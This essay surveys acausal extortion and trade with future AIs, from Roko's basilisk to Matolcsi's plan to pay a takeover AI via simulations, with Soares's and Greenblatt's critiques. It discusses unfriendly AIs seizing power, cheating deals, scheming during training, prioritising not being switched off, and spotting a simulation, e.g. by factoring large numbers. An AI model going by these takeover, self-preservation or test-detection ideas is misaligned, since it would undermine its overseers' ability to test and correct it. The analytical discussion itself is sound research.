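Roko deleted his posts and left the site. He later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and in 2020 he argued that the basilisk fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager, because people can imagine many possible AIs with conflicting demands. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015. In a 2016 survey of the forum's past and present users, 1,606 people answered a question about whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of these, 79.4% said no, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% simply said yes. The respondents chose to take part, and a person can be anxious about an argument without accepting it, so these figures do not measure how many users believed it.

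### Splitting the timeline

Years later, a writer on another forum proposed a way to protect against extinction, which they called splitting the timeline. When people have to choose between two major policies and can't tell which is safer, they should let a quantum measurement decide. Each policy would then go ahead in some branches, so humanity might survive in one group of branches even if it died out in the other.

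Suppose policies A and B carry independent 50% risks of extinction, which come from our ignorance of facts that are the same in every branch, such as whether a particular method for making AI safe works. If everyone follows A, humanity survives either in all the branches or in none. If a quantum measurement assigns half the branch weight to each policy, there is a 25% chance that both succeed, a 50% chance that exactly one does, and a 25% chance that both fail.

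| | Survives everywhere | Survives in half, by weight | Survives nowhere | Expected surviving weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A everywhere** | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| **Quantum choice between A and B** | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Splitting raises the chance that humanity survives in some branch from 50% to 75%, and raises the chance that it dies out in some branch by the same amount. The expected surviving weight stays at 50%, and so does any person's chance of survival in her own branch.

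The benefit depends on how closely the two risks are linked. If their correlation is ρ, the chance that some branch survives is

0.75 − 0.25ρ

If a quantum measurement decides the colour of a house, ρ is practically 1, because the same AI or asteroid would kill everyone whatever the colour, and the chance that anyone survives in some branch stays at 50%. If it decides between two policies that fail in exactly opposite circumstances, ρ is −1 and survival in some branch is certain. One commenter suggested that whether to speed up American AI research might be a choice of this second kind, if doing so would either greatly increase the danger or nearly remove it and nobody could tell which.

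The proposal's author wanted to randomise decisions as important as whether a large foundation should invest in OpenAI. He also suggested supplying the public with quantum random numbers, for example through cryptocurrency contracts, in the hope that many small changes would add up. He thought this might cost less than $10 million to start. The European Summer Program on Rationality, a camp for teenagers, had already used quantum randomness to decide whether to admit some of its students.

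Several commenters doubted that people need to split branches deliberately. Quantum effects influence the random motion of molecules, which in turn affects how nerve cells fire and how genes mix in egg and sperm cells. Within a few generations, different branches would contain different people making different decisions. The author replied that some disasters may be hard to avoid by accident. Small differences between branches would not have prevented the industrial revolution, and perhaps they would not prevent an unfriendly AI. But when a decision is so close that people are willing to let a quantum device make it, ordinary accidents have probably already led to the opposite decision in many branches.

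The improvement from 50% to 75% disappears if tiny branches count, because humanity almost certainly survives in a few of them whatever anyone does. The percentages are better read as the chance that humanity survives in a substantial share of the branches, say at least 40% by weight.

Anyone who values a future in proportion to its branch weight should be indifferent to this, because the expected surviving weight is unchanged. Counting every branch equally would not be a sensible alternative, because it would imply that a person could do the most good by repeatedly measuring atomic spins. Each measurement would double the number of happy worlds without improving anyone's life.

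Splitting makes sense for someone who thinks the first surviving branches matter more than later ones. The author compared this to wanting at least one family member to survive a disaster, in addition to wanting as many as possible to survive. Suppose a person values survival by the square root of the surviving weight, so that survival in half the branches is worth about 71% as much as survival in all of them. Following A everywhere is then worth 0.5 on average, and splitting is worth 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.60. But if it is especially good that humanity survives somewhere, it may be equally bad that it dies out somewhere, and splitting makes both more likely.

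Acausal trade could provide another reason to split. If people in surviving branches could trade with unfriendly AIs to spare people in other branches, and a few surviving branches could secure nearly as much as many could, it would be worth giving up some chance of surviving in every branch to make survival in at least some branches more likely.

A commenter offered a different argument for gambling when the outlook is poor. If humanity needs 500 units of progress to survive, a 1% chance of 501 is better than a guaranteed 409. This is a good reason to gamble, but an ordinary coin flip would work as well as a quantum lottery. As with the billionaire trick, gambling helps because a large success is worth disproportionately more than a small one.

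Randomising also has a drawback whenever one policy looks better. If A offers a 60% chance of survival and B offers 50%, splitting evenly between them raises the chance that some branches survive from 60% to 80%, but lowers the expected surviving weight from 60% to 55%. For people who measure success by weight, that is a loss of one twelfth.

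## Threats from AIs that do not yet exist

Roko's post concerned a friendly AI that might punish people for doing too little to bring it about. Other people have feared coercion by unfriendly AIs, acting alone or in coalition. Both would be acausal threats, which work, if at all, only because the target predicts the threatener. The AI sends no message and does not yet exist when the target chooses. Superintelligent AIs might also extort one another. Some writers take that possibility much more seriously, because the main reason for doubting threats against people alive today does not apply.

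To coerce Ana today, a future AI would have to meet five conditions:

1. It comes into existence.
2. It can identify Ana and work out how she would have responded to different policies on its part.
3. Ana can predict the AI well enough for her choice to depend on which policy it really has.
4. Carrying out the threat when she refuses is a policy that serves the AI's goals.
5. Giving in is Ana's best policy.

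### What each side has to know

Some powerful AI may well exist one day, but a threat has to come from a particular AI with a specific goal. Ana cannot know which of many possible AIs people will build. Making one more likely makes its rivals less likely, so by obeying one she may be defying another.

An AI in Ana's future could learn much about her from messages, bank records and forum posts. Those records show what she did, but the AI would need to know what she would have done if its policy had been different. If Ana gave money to an AI laboratory because her brother works there, the AI would have gained nothing by threatening her. An AI in a branch that split off a century ago would not have the records, since she may never have existed in its history.

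Ana's limited ability to predict the AI is a much bigger obstacle. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) quotes Yudkowsky's 2014 statement about Roko's argument. An AI that hoped to influence Ana this way would do best if she believed the threat and it never used any resources to carry it out. Her fear alone therefore gives the AI no motive to follow through. Her choice has to depend on whether the AI really would, and she could tell that only if she knew the AI extremely well. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable even if they tried. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before attempting to simulate an AI that might make threats.

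One anxious forum participant replied that a prediction need not be so detailed. A weak chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves, but can be fairly sure that it would rather lose a pawn than a queen. Similarly, people might predict that an AI will want to exist. This is a fair point about the AI's goals, but it doesn't answer Ana's question. An AI that means to carry out its threat and an AI that is bluffing both want to exist, so this prediction doesn't help her tell them apart.

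### Whether the AI would carry out the threat

The commenters who rejected Roko's argument in 2010 had a point, because an AI that reasons causally would gain nothing by punishing Ana once she has made her choice. It might commit to carrying out its threats from then on, just as a causal decision theorist should commit herself on Monday if someone will copy her on Tuesday. But this would affect only later predictions, and Ana made hers years before.

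Yudkowsky does not rely on this argument, because he rejects causal decision theory. A theory that lets two agents cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma might also let an agent honour a threat after the fact. The temptation to bluff remains, however, and a version of the rule for acausal trade shows how strong it is. Let b be what the AI gains if Ana gives in, and c what it pays to carry out the threat if she doesn't. Write p for the chance that she gives in if the AI really would punish her, and q for the chance that she gives in if it is bluffing. An AI that punishes refusal can expect bp − c(1 − p), while a bluffer can expect bq, so punishing pays only if

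b(p − q) > c(1 − p)

Suppose b is 3, c is 1, and Ana has a 30% chance of giving in. If she can't tell a real threat from a bluff, p and q are both 0.3. The AI that punishes averages 0.2, and the bluffer averages 0.9.

One reader asked why the AI wouldn't punish people if doing so made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. It might, if punishment took few enough resources. For an AI with the resources of a galaxy, c could be a millionth instead of 1, and then p would have to exceed q by only about one part in four million. So the fact that punishment uses resources is weak reassurance. It matters more that Ana's beliefs contain practically no information about the AI's real policy. There is no good reason to think p − q is positive, though nobody can show that it is exactly zero. It could well be negative, because people who foresaw that an AI would torture them would try to stop anyone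 from building it, as Roko wanted to.

### A policy of refusing

Suppose Ana could recognise a real threat. The AI demands something that would leave her 3 units worse off and the AI 3 units better off. If she refuses, the AI does her 10 units of harm and loses 1 unit itself by doing so.

| | Ana would give in | Ana would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **AI threatens and means it** | Ana −3, AI +3 | Ana −10, AI −1 |
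| **AI makes no threat** | Ana 0, AI 0 | Ana 0, AI 0 |

Once the threat is in place, giving in looks better for Ana, since she loses 3 instead of 10. But an AI that can read her policy gains 3 by threatening her if she would give in and loses 1 if she would refuse, so it threatens her only if she would give in. She therefore loses 3 if her policy is to give in and nothing if it is to refuse. Some forum writers therefore say that whether acausal extortion works is partly the target's choice, because people who act on such threats create the incentive to make them.

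The protection depends on how accurately the AI judges her policy. Suppose it is right with probability a, and threatens her whenever it thinks she would give in. She then loses 3a on average if her policy is to give in, and 10(1 − a) if it is to refuse. Refusing is better if a is above 10/13, or about 77%. If the threatened harm is 1,000 instead of 10, refusing is better only if the AI is right more than about 99.7% of the time. A target who expects mistakes therefore has more reason to give in to extreme threats than to mild ones.

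The AI gains 3 when someone gives in to a threat and loses 1 when someone refuses, so it breaks even if a quarter of the people it threatens give in. If fewer than a quarter of all people would give in and the AI can't tell who they are, it loses on average by threatening anyone. Each person who refuses therefore also makes threats against everyone else less worthwhile.

### Commitments, offers and spite

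The AI might resolve to threaten Ana regardless of her policy. She would then do better to give in, which would make the resolution worthwhile for the AI. She can respond by resolving to refuse regardless of the AI's policy. The same contest arose over Nelson's plan, in which humans would threaten an AI.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a chance s that the AI will threaten her regardless of her policy, and that otherwise it reads her policy perfectly. She loses 10s on average if she refuses and 3 either way if she gives in, so she should refuse if s is below 30%. The AI gains by committing to threaten if it thinks she is less than 75% likely to refuse. Both conditions can easily hold at once. If Ana puts s at 20% and the AI puts the chance of her refusal at 50%, she commits to refusing, the AI commits to threatening and carries out the threat, and both end up worse off than with no threat.

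Thomas Schelling analysed such commitments between human bargainers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer can gain by visibly binding himself before the other side does the same. Agents who never communicate cannot show each other their commitments, and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to commit first. Some participants in these discussions conclude that commitment becomes redundant, because each side has a policy and responds to the other's. That removes the race to commit first but doesn't settle which pair of policies the two sides will have.

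The chance s must also include AIs that threaten for reasons other than calculation. An AI might value the suffering of its opponents, or its training might have left it with a habit of retaliation. Human terrorists sometimes carry out punishments because their ideology demands it, even when this does their cause no good, and people who know about the ideology take their threats more seriously. Refusing gives such an agent no reason to stop, but it is still the better policy in the example as long as these agents and the AIs that have bound themselves make up less than 30% of the possibilities in total.

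Anyone who wants to refuse threats but accept fair trades must be able to tell them apart. A common test is to ask what the other side would do if it had no hope of influencing anyone. A paperclip maximizer that would take apart an inhabited planet for its metal, but spares it in return for resources, is making an offer. If it would have left the planet alone, and harms the inhabitants only because someone refused its demand, it made a threat. Applying the test requires knowing what an AI would have done in different circumstances, which is difficult to find out even for an AI that people can examine. An extorter could also try to defeat the test by changing its own goals so that it wants to do the harm anyway, since its demand would then count as an offer.

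### Coalitions and norms

In 2025 The New York Times quoted a blog post by Ziz LaSota, who had been part of the rationalist community around LessWrong. LaSota wrote that she had come to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her for as long as the universe lasted if she kept trying to save the world. Prosecutors have charged several of her associates over killings in 2022 and 2025, but the quoted passage is not evidence of why anyone committed a crime.

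This is almost the reverse of Roko's fear, because the coalition would punish someone for trying to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody could satisfy both the coalition and Roko's AI.

A coalition would also be hard to sustain. Suppose 100 unfriendly AIs with different goals are equally likely to be the one that comes into existence. Whichever one does exist has to use its own resources to punish people, while 99% of the benefit of the policy goes to AIs that want other things and might have existed instead. It would do so only if it expected that the others would have done the same in its place, so the coalition would itself have to be a successful acausal trade. Defenders of the idea reply that nearly all unfriendly AIs would share an interest in gaining control of resources. Opponents answer that such AIs may differ from one another as much as they differ from humans. A coalition also doesn't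 help Ana predict its members, because she would have to understand the bargain between them as well as their individual policies.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, expects civilisations that can influence one another without contact to reason about norms that almost all of them could accept. In *Acausal Normalcy* (2023), he compares this to moral philosophy. If such civilisations exist, there are probably very many of them, so simulating each possible partner and negotiating separately would be inefficient. He therefore argues that people are wrong to imagine acausal trade as a series of bargains with individual AIs.

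Critch uses a result called Payor's lemma to show that such reasoning need not go round in circles. Let x be the statement that every civilisation follows some norm, and let ☐x mean that x is provable. Suppose the civilisations follow the norm whenever they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. In symbols, their rule is ☐(☐x → x) → x. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. x → (☐x → x), because a true statement follows from any assumption.
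2. ☐x → ☐(☐x → x), because line 1 turns any proof of x into a proof of ☐x → x.
3. ☐x → x, from line 2 and the rule.
4. ☐(☐x → x), because lines 1 to 3 are a proof of ☐x → x.
5. x, from line 4 and the rule.

No civilisation had to simulate another that was simulating it. But the lemma applies only to agents that have adopted the rule and can prove things about one another, and it doesn't show that unknown AIs would be among them. It also works for any x, so it would prove that civilisations with the corresponding rule all give in to threats.

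Critch therefore needs a separate reason to expect good norms. He suggests that respect for boundaries may be very common, because living things depend on boundaries such as cell membranes and skin, and societies on boundaries such as homes and national borders. His examples are asking for consent before entering someone's house or visiting another civilisation's planet. Extortion would violate a norm like that, and other civilisations could refuse to trade with AIs that practise it.

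This makes a universe full of extorters seem less likely, but it is still a conjecture about minds nobody has observed. One reader pointed out that the more powerful a civilisation is, the less it may need anyone's cooperation. A norm among superintelligences might also exclude humans, as human morality excludes microbes. Critch himself doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey such norms, and he does not offer them as a solution to AI safety. He does believe that, when reasoned through carefully, thinking about acausal trade poses no powerful danger.

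### The distress these ideas cause

According to Raemon, LessWrong's moderators noticed about one new user a month who was frightened by Roko's basilisk or something similar. Other users would explain why the threat doesn't work, and the newcomer would ask about a special case they had not covered. Raemon had never found an explanation that fully satisfied such a person, and thought many were caught in a loop in which each attempt to understand the threat made them more anxious.

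Yudkowsky's caution may have made this worse. In the 2014 statement he said there were further obstacles to such threats, but that he would not describe them in case his reasoning was flawed. That does little to reassure a reader who already suspects a gap in the published arguments.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* also gives an argument that doesn't depend on decision theory. If acausal threats can't affect people, worrying about them is a waste of time. If they somehow could, thinking about them in more detail would presumably increase the danger. Either way, a distressed person has no reason to keep thinking about them. This is sensible advice, but it can sound menacing to someone who fears having thought too much already. Yudkowsky makes a more useful point for that person, which is that worrying about an AI is very far from knowing what it would do.

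The practical suggestions are sleep, exercise, time with friends, and a therapist if the worry persists. Someone whose friends dismiss the subject could ask one of them to take it seriously for one or two conversations, to understand it well enough to move on. Raemon guesses that over 30% of people who stay anxious about it for more than a month have symptoms of depression or anxiety that need medical attention. Raemon says these are guesses, having never watched anyone go from being very worried to not being worried, but knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and are not troubled by it.

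### Extortion between superintelligences

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, agreed in a reply to Raemon's post that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work. But he worries about what happens after people build advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values, because the argument that humans are safe would then no longer apply.

Ana can't tell a bluff from a real threat, but two superintelligences might predict each other well enough to do so, perhaps by proving things about each other's programs. An AI that didn't carry out its threats would then gain nothing by making them, and p could be far above q. A friendly AI would also be an obvious target, because if it cares about people in other branches or distant parts of the universe, an extorter there could threaten to harm them. An AI that cared only about its own surroundings would be immune to that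 kind of threat, but would also have nothing to gain from acausal trade.

Better prediction also helps the target, since an extorter that predicts a friendly AI will refuse has no reason to threaten it. Much then depends on which commitments the AIs make and how early they make them, and a friendly AI could choose badly before it understood the problem. Wei Dai thinks that fully understanding it requires answering philosophical questions that people probably won't resolve soon without help from superintelligence. He wants civilisation to preserve and improve its ability to reason about philosophy. He also wants AIs that can correct their users' philosophical mistakes rather than merely defer to them.

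One forum commenter ranked harmful acausal interactions, such as an AI in another universe blackmailing our AI into torturing everyone, as the most important source of risks of astronomical suffering. Another found this so far-fetched that it sounded mad. A third considered acausal cooperation very important but preferred to work on ordinary conflict between AIs that share a world, which has thousands of historical precedents. Progress on ordinary conflict might also help with the acausal kind, because any AI, whatever its goals, would benefit from a good method for avoiding destructive threats.

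*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) develops a method for making threats less harmful, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. The owner of an AI agent gives it an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about, such as preventing the destruction of a worthless object. The agent treats a threat against the object just as seriously as a threat against its owner. A threatener can then get just as much by threatening the object, and if negotiations fail and the threatener carries out the threat, it destroys something of no value.

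In the earlier game, this would leave the AI's payoffs unchanged and reduce the harm from a carried-out threat from 10 to almost nothing. Threats would be as common as before, and the agent would give in as often. That is worse than successful refusal, but it means the threatener loses nothing by going along with the arrangement. The owner also doesn't have to judge which side has the stronger bargaining position.

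The method works only if the threatener believes that the extra goal is real. Even then, a threatener who sees the two goals as equally good targets might choose the original one, which is the one the owner cares about. The owner could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, but then a threatener who failed to notice the extra goal would be refused more often and do more real harm. If the AIs cannot communicate, the threatener would have to predict the extra goal instead of being told about it.

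## Paying an unfriendly AI from the branches where humanity succeeds

People who expect an AI to resist threats can offer it payment instead. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi supposes that in some branches humanity builds a friendly AI and comes to control a large part of the universe. People in those branches would simulate many societies in which an unfriendly AI has just taken over, and would give real planets to each simulated AI that left its humans alive. As in Nelson's 2007 plan, an AI that had really taken over could not rule out being in a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare its humans.

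Matolcsi says none of his arguments are new. But he specifies how much humanity would give the AI and what the AI would have to do in return, which makes his proposal much easier to test than Nelson's.

### Ten planets for one

The simulators watch for what Matolcsi calls the approved behaviour, in which the AI, after taking over, prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leaves people unharmed. It then rewrites its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the people on Earth. People must be free to live there for at least a billion years, and the AI may interfere only as much as it must to stop them from wiping themselves out. The simulators have their own superintelligent AIs check whether the change will last. If it will, the simulators reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets, to use as it likes provided it doesn't torture anyone. If the AI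 harms people, or starts investigating whether it is in a simulation before it has changed its code, the simulators stop it, and the most it can then expect is a server to run on.

Suppose the AI values planets in proportion to their number, and let s again be the probability it gives to being in the simulation. Sparing humanity costs it one planet if it is in the real world and earns it ten if it isn't, so it comes out ahead if

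10s > 1 − s

which holds when s is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. For a payment of k planets, the threshold is 1/(k + 1). If the AI sees only an even chance that its simulators will pay, the ten planets are worth five to it and s has to exceed 1/6.

Matolcsi would deduct from the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two for leaving some people permanently alive and free. At two planets, the threshold is one third. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants didn't really object to.

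### Why the AI must commit before it investigates

Suppose s is one half. An AI that commits at once to sparing humanity can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets. If the simulators let it first find out whether it was in a simulation, it could spare humanity only there and expect 5. It would always prefer to find out, and the people in the real branch would die. The simulators therefore have to refuse payment to any AI that investigates first. Matolcsi's examples of investigating include building successors clever enough to see through the deception, and colonising space on a scale that would force the simulators to simulate a much larger world.

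Once the AI has changed its code, it may do all of this. As it spreads through space, it will become more and more confident that it is in the real world, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

The proposal requires an AI that is clever enough to take over the world and bind itself permanently, but not yet clever enough to tell a simulation from reality. Matolcsi admits that to bind itself and its successors, the AI would in effect have to solve the alignment problem. He would let it take as long as it needed, and points out that it should solve this problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself. He is also confident that the simulations could be good enough to fool the AI. In the worst case, the simulators could use real planets under a false sky, let life evolve there until it built an AI, and watch through tiny robots.

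Some AIs could infer from the simulators' ethics that they are not in a simulation. Matolcsi insists that everyone the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious or played by willing actors, and would otherwise give them a good afterlife. But some of the simulated AIs must be conscious, because otherwise a conscious AI would know it was in the real world. An AI that is miserable as long as any part of the universe isn't paperclips would also know this, since decent simulators would never have made it. Matolcsi accepts that his proposal gives such an AI no reason to spare anyone.

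Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who discussed the proposal at length with Matolcsi and others, raised a problem of timing. An AI sacrifices the most by leaving people alive during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may still be bad at predicting what humans in other branches would do. If those humans know that its early actions don't depend on what they do, they have no reason to compensate it for those actions. Greenblatt thought humans might solve this by making a clear and binding commitment beforehand.

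### Whether the simulations are needed

Matolcsi believes his proposal is basically an acausal trade. Humans give up ten planets in the branches where they succeed, in exchange for the AI giving up one planet in the branches where it succeeds. He prefers to describe the proposal in terms of simulations because he finds acausal trade confusing to reason about.

As in Nelson's plan, an AI that values planets linearly cares about the total payment, not the number of simulations. If humanity has a 1% chance of succeeding, ten simulations that pay ten planets each are just enough, and so is one that pays 100. Several critics therefore called the simulations a distraction. If the AI follows a logical decision theory, humans only have to predict what it would do and pay accordingly.

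Matolcsi accepted this for an ideally rational AI, but doubted that the first AI to take over would be one. A less sophisticated AI might ignore a trade with another branch but still worry that it was in a simulation. Running a million simulations and giving the AI ten planets for each takes hardly more resources than running one and giving it ten million, so he would run a million simulations to influence both kinds of AI. He also thought people might have to run simulations anyway to predict what the AI would do.

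One commenter pointed out that the unfriendly AI could respond as it could to Nelson's plan, by later simulating its younger self and letting those copies do as they pleased. If humanity succeeds in 1% of branches and runs 1,000 simulations in each, and the AI runs 1,000 in each of the other 99%, the AI's simulations will outnumber humanity's 99 to 1. This could reassure a young AI that cares only about its own survival. But it shouldn't affect a paperclip maximizer that counts clips everywhere, because it would have used the planets it gives its copies for clips anyway, while humanity's ten planets would otherwise hold no clips.

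### AIs that can get enough

An AI may want only to survive, to protect its reward signal, or to finish a task that is huge but limited. One more planet is worth almost nothing to such an AI, whose main concern is not being switched off. Matolcsi would ask more of it, namely that it build a successor that shares human values and then hand over power. The successor would have a built-in duty to protect the old AI and leave it room to finish its task. In return, he offers the AI a chance of survival that depends on how much it cooperates. The last column gives illustrative figures for the AI's chances in the real world, where controlling everything is slightly safer.

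| What the AI does | Survives if in the simulation | Survives if in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| **Hands power to a friendly successor** | 100% | 99% |
| **Keeps power but spares humanity** | 50% | 99.8% |
| **Harms people unnecessarily** | 25% at most | 99.9% |

With these figures, sparing humanity is better for the AI than harming it once s is above about 0.4%, and handing over power is best once s is above about 1.6%. So people might get back nearly the whole universe even from an AI that thinks it is very probably in the real world.

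Greenblatt explained why this is probably too good to be true. If an AI will give up a universe for a small chance of being in the right simulation, humans won't be the only ones to take advantage of it. Others could run simulations that reward it for serving their goals, and everyone would have to offer it more until nobody got a good deal. Matolcsi agreed that his larger demand would probably fail, though he still saw some chance that the AI would think of humanity's simulators first.

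The larger reward could also encourage AIs to take over to collect it. Matolcsi therefore proposes that if a simulated AI could have schemed but chose to let its developers train it to share human values, the simulators should save a copy from before its values changed. They would later revive that copy and reward it at least as well as an AI that seized power and then gave it back.

### Soares's case against bargaining

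Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute). Soares had written a 2022 post, "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things", to correct the belief that AIs following a logical decision theory would be cooperative by nature and friendly to everyone.

Such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. In Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are full whatever the player does, so a follower of logical decision theory takes both. She also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would cooperate anyway. In the trading rule b(p − q) > c, this means that p equals q. Two superintelligent AIs that understand each other may cooperate because each one's choice depends on the other's, but Soares thinks humans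 are much more like the rock.

Suppose a person has a paperclip maximizer locked in a box and offers to release it in return for half the universe. She studies its code, can't fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. That gives her a quarter of the universe on average, which is better than she expects from the next AI, so she lets it out. But she would also have released an AI that meant to cheat, and because she can't enforce the deal afterward, a cheat gets twice as many paperclips. An honest AI would do better than a cheat only if she understood their minds well enough to tell them apart. With that much understanding, Soares argues, she could probably have built a friendly AI instead. She would also have to say exactly what she wanted done with her half, which is one of the main unsolved problems in alignment.

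Soares doesn't expect it to help if developers today keep a young AI in a series of simulated worlds so that it never knows when it has reached the real one. He thinks the AI would recognize the real world because it would be the first with a convincing account of how the AI came to exist, and the first with enough computing power to match that account. The AI could also test whether it is in a simulation by trying a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring a very large number, because simulators with little computing power couldn't supply the answer.

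Soares also considers a promise to run simulations later, using the half of the universe that the AI hands over. If people gave back 1% of the universe in return for its cooperation, the AI would end up with 51% instead of 100%. They could threaten to make its simulated copies suffer if it refused, but he expects an AI that follows logical decision theory to ignore threats. Like Vassar, he sees no particular reason for unknown simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans rather than for, say, filling the universe with corkscrews.

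### What payment from another branch changes

Most of these arguments don't apply to Matolcsi's proposal. The simulators are a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, so they can build far better simulations than anyone can today. Those resources come from branches where humanity succeeded, so the simulators can offer more than they ask for. Humans in the AI's branch don't have to inspect it or hold it to a promise, because friendly superintelligences do the checking inside the simulations, and a real AI that accepts the deal commits itself to keeping it.

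Describing what people want also becomes easier. Matolcsi asks only that the AI leave people alive and free, not that it create the best possible future. He compares the AI's task to its training, when it had to predict what humans would approve of. The simulators can reward the AI for a good guess, while a friendly AI that runs the universe has to get much more right.

Matolcsi replies to Soares's point about corkscrews that an AI wondering who would simulate Earth at this moment in history should consider Earth's own descendants. They have at least as much reason to do it as anyone else, and some of them will remember being afraid for their families. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI could read it and see that some humans intended to pay. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* makes a similar offer directly to an AI, in which humans who avoided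 building a paperclip maximizer would make paperclips for one that treated its simulated humans well.

Whether the plan is a threat depends on what the AI values. If the simulators had no hope of influencing a paperclip maximizer, they would keep their planets and never simulate it. A maximizer that refuses the deal therefore ends up with no fewer paperclips than if it had never been simulated, so the ten planets are an offer. An AI that cares about how well its copies do on average can be made worse off, because the simulators create many copies that do badly if it refuses. Soares called this a threat in the technical sense and expected a sane AI to ignore it. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to gain something from having existed, so even an uncooperative one may get a server or a 25% chance of survival. But that doesn't fully answer Soares, because these copies would still lower the average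 for an AI with one safe copy in the real world.

Soares at first criticized the proposal as a request for the whole universe in front of the AI, but withdrew that criticism when Greenblatt pointed out that the request is for one planet. He still doubted that the successful branches could afford to pay, mainly because he expects them to have very little weight compared with the branches that fail. He also objected to the word "bamboozle". Matolcsi himself says there is no clever trick, and that people in the more successful worlds pay to save those in the less fortunate ones.

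### Why anyone would give ten planets for one

Suppose humanity controls ten billion planets in one branch and none in another branch of equal weight. In the trade, people give up ten planets in the first branch and get one in the second, which leaves them with nine fewer in total. Someone who thinks twice as many planets are always twice as good should refuse.

The trade benefits both sides only because they value planets differently. It is attractive to people whose values have diminishing returns. If a person values each branch by the square root of the number of planets humans have there, losing ten of the ten billion lowers her total by about 0.00005, while going from none to one in the other branch raises it by 1, so she gains 20,000 times as much as she loses. The paperclip maximizer also gains, because it cares about planets in every branch and ends up with nine more than before.

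The diminishing returns have to apply to each branch separately. If she took the square root of the total number of planets across both branches, she would refuse, because the trade reduces that total. One commenter doubted that anyone could consistently hold the values the trade requires. People who want human society to continue somewhere already have that in the successful branch, and people who want as many human societies as possible could use the ten planets to create ten new societies there.

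Matolcsi admitted that the commenter was probably right, and said that arguments like this had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. But he didn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and a new Earth somewhere else wouldn't save them. He compared his moral views to a parliament in which the common-sense factions held far more than one seat in a hundred million, which would be enough to provide the resources for the trade. Greenblatt was less sure what ordinary moral views imply. He thought people who hold them would find it reasonable to rescue aliens who would have rescued us, but would not consider it good to run simulations for this purpose.

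Soares had suggested that returns might even increase with size. He thought one big universe could be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, because people have more fun together than in separate rooms. Matolcsi found it baffling that someone who warns parents that AI will probably kill their children would refuse to spend a billionth of the future's resources on saving them.

Only a few people would have to agree. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own one part in a hundred million.

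Humans in the successful branches might later decide not to pay. Matolcsi wanted to commit while he was still afraid for the people he loves, because after a million safe years he might no longer see why he should give up ten good planets. He described the commitment as his present self yelling at his future self to help anyway. Another participant replied that this wouldn't bind anyone, just as an adult ignores his childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought a rich adult probably would keep a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on them. The other participant wasn't convinced, because even a tiny share of the universe could be a serious loss to people who had found a good use for all of it.

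Greenblatt thought an advance commitment was needed only under fairly narrow assumptions, since people who care about the other branches can pay when the time comes. Others warned that acausal trade might hold dangers nobody understands yet, such as blackmail. Matolcsi eventually made a weaker promise to argue for the plan and put a significant part of his own resources into it, as long as no new reason against it had emerged and it required giving up no more than a small fraction of the universe.

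### The cost of delay

The AI would give up more than one planet by sparing humanity. The fastest way to expand into space may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. Leaving people alive would slow the AI down, and galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, one part in five billion of the total. If aliens are also expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million.

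To keep the ten-to-one ratio, the simulators would have to pay up to one part in ten million of their resources instead of ten planets. If both sides control equal amounts, the threshold for s is still 1/11. Greenblatt expected the right payment to be between a billionth and a ten-millionth. He thought Soares's post was a good argument against getting a large share of the universe from an AI, but a weak one against getting a share this small.

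Greenblatt (2025) develops the point in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimating that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as software might use a trillionth or less. Even a very weak motive could therefore be enough, whether the AI cares slightly about humans or someone else offers it something in return for sparing them. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a weak motive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to such a minor goal. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that a weak motive exists and is enough. The figure covers kindness and trade with aliens as well as acausal trade, so it isn't an estimate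 of how likely Matolcsi's plan is to work.

Yudkowsky had already argued that we can't count on an AI to spare Earth just because doing so would take little of its energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only 0.000000045% of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares asking for this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. A reader of Greenblatt's notes similarly argued that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, as many humans would.

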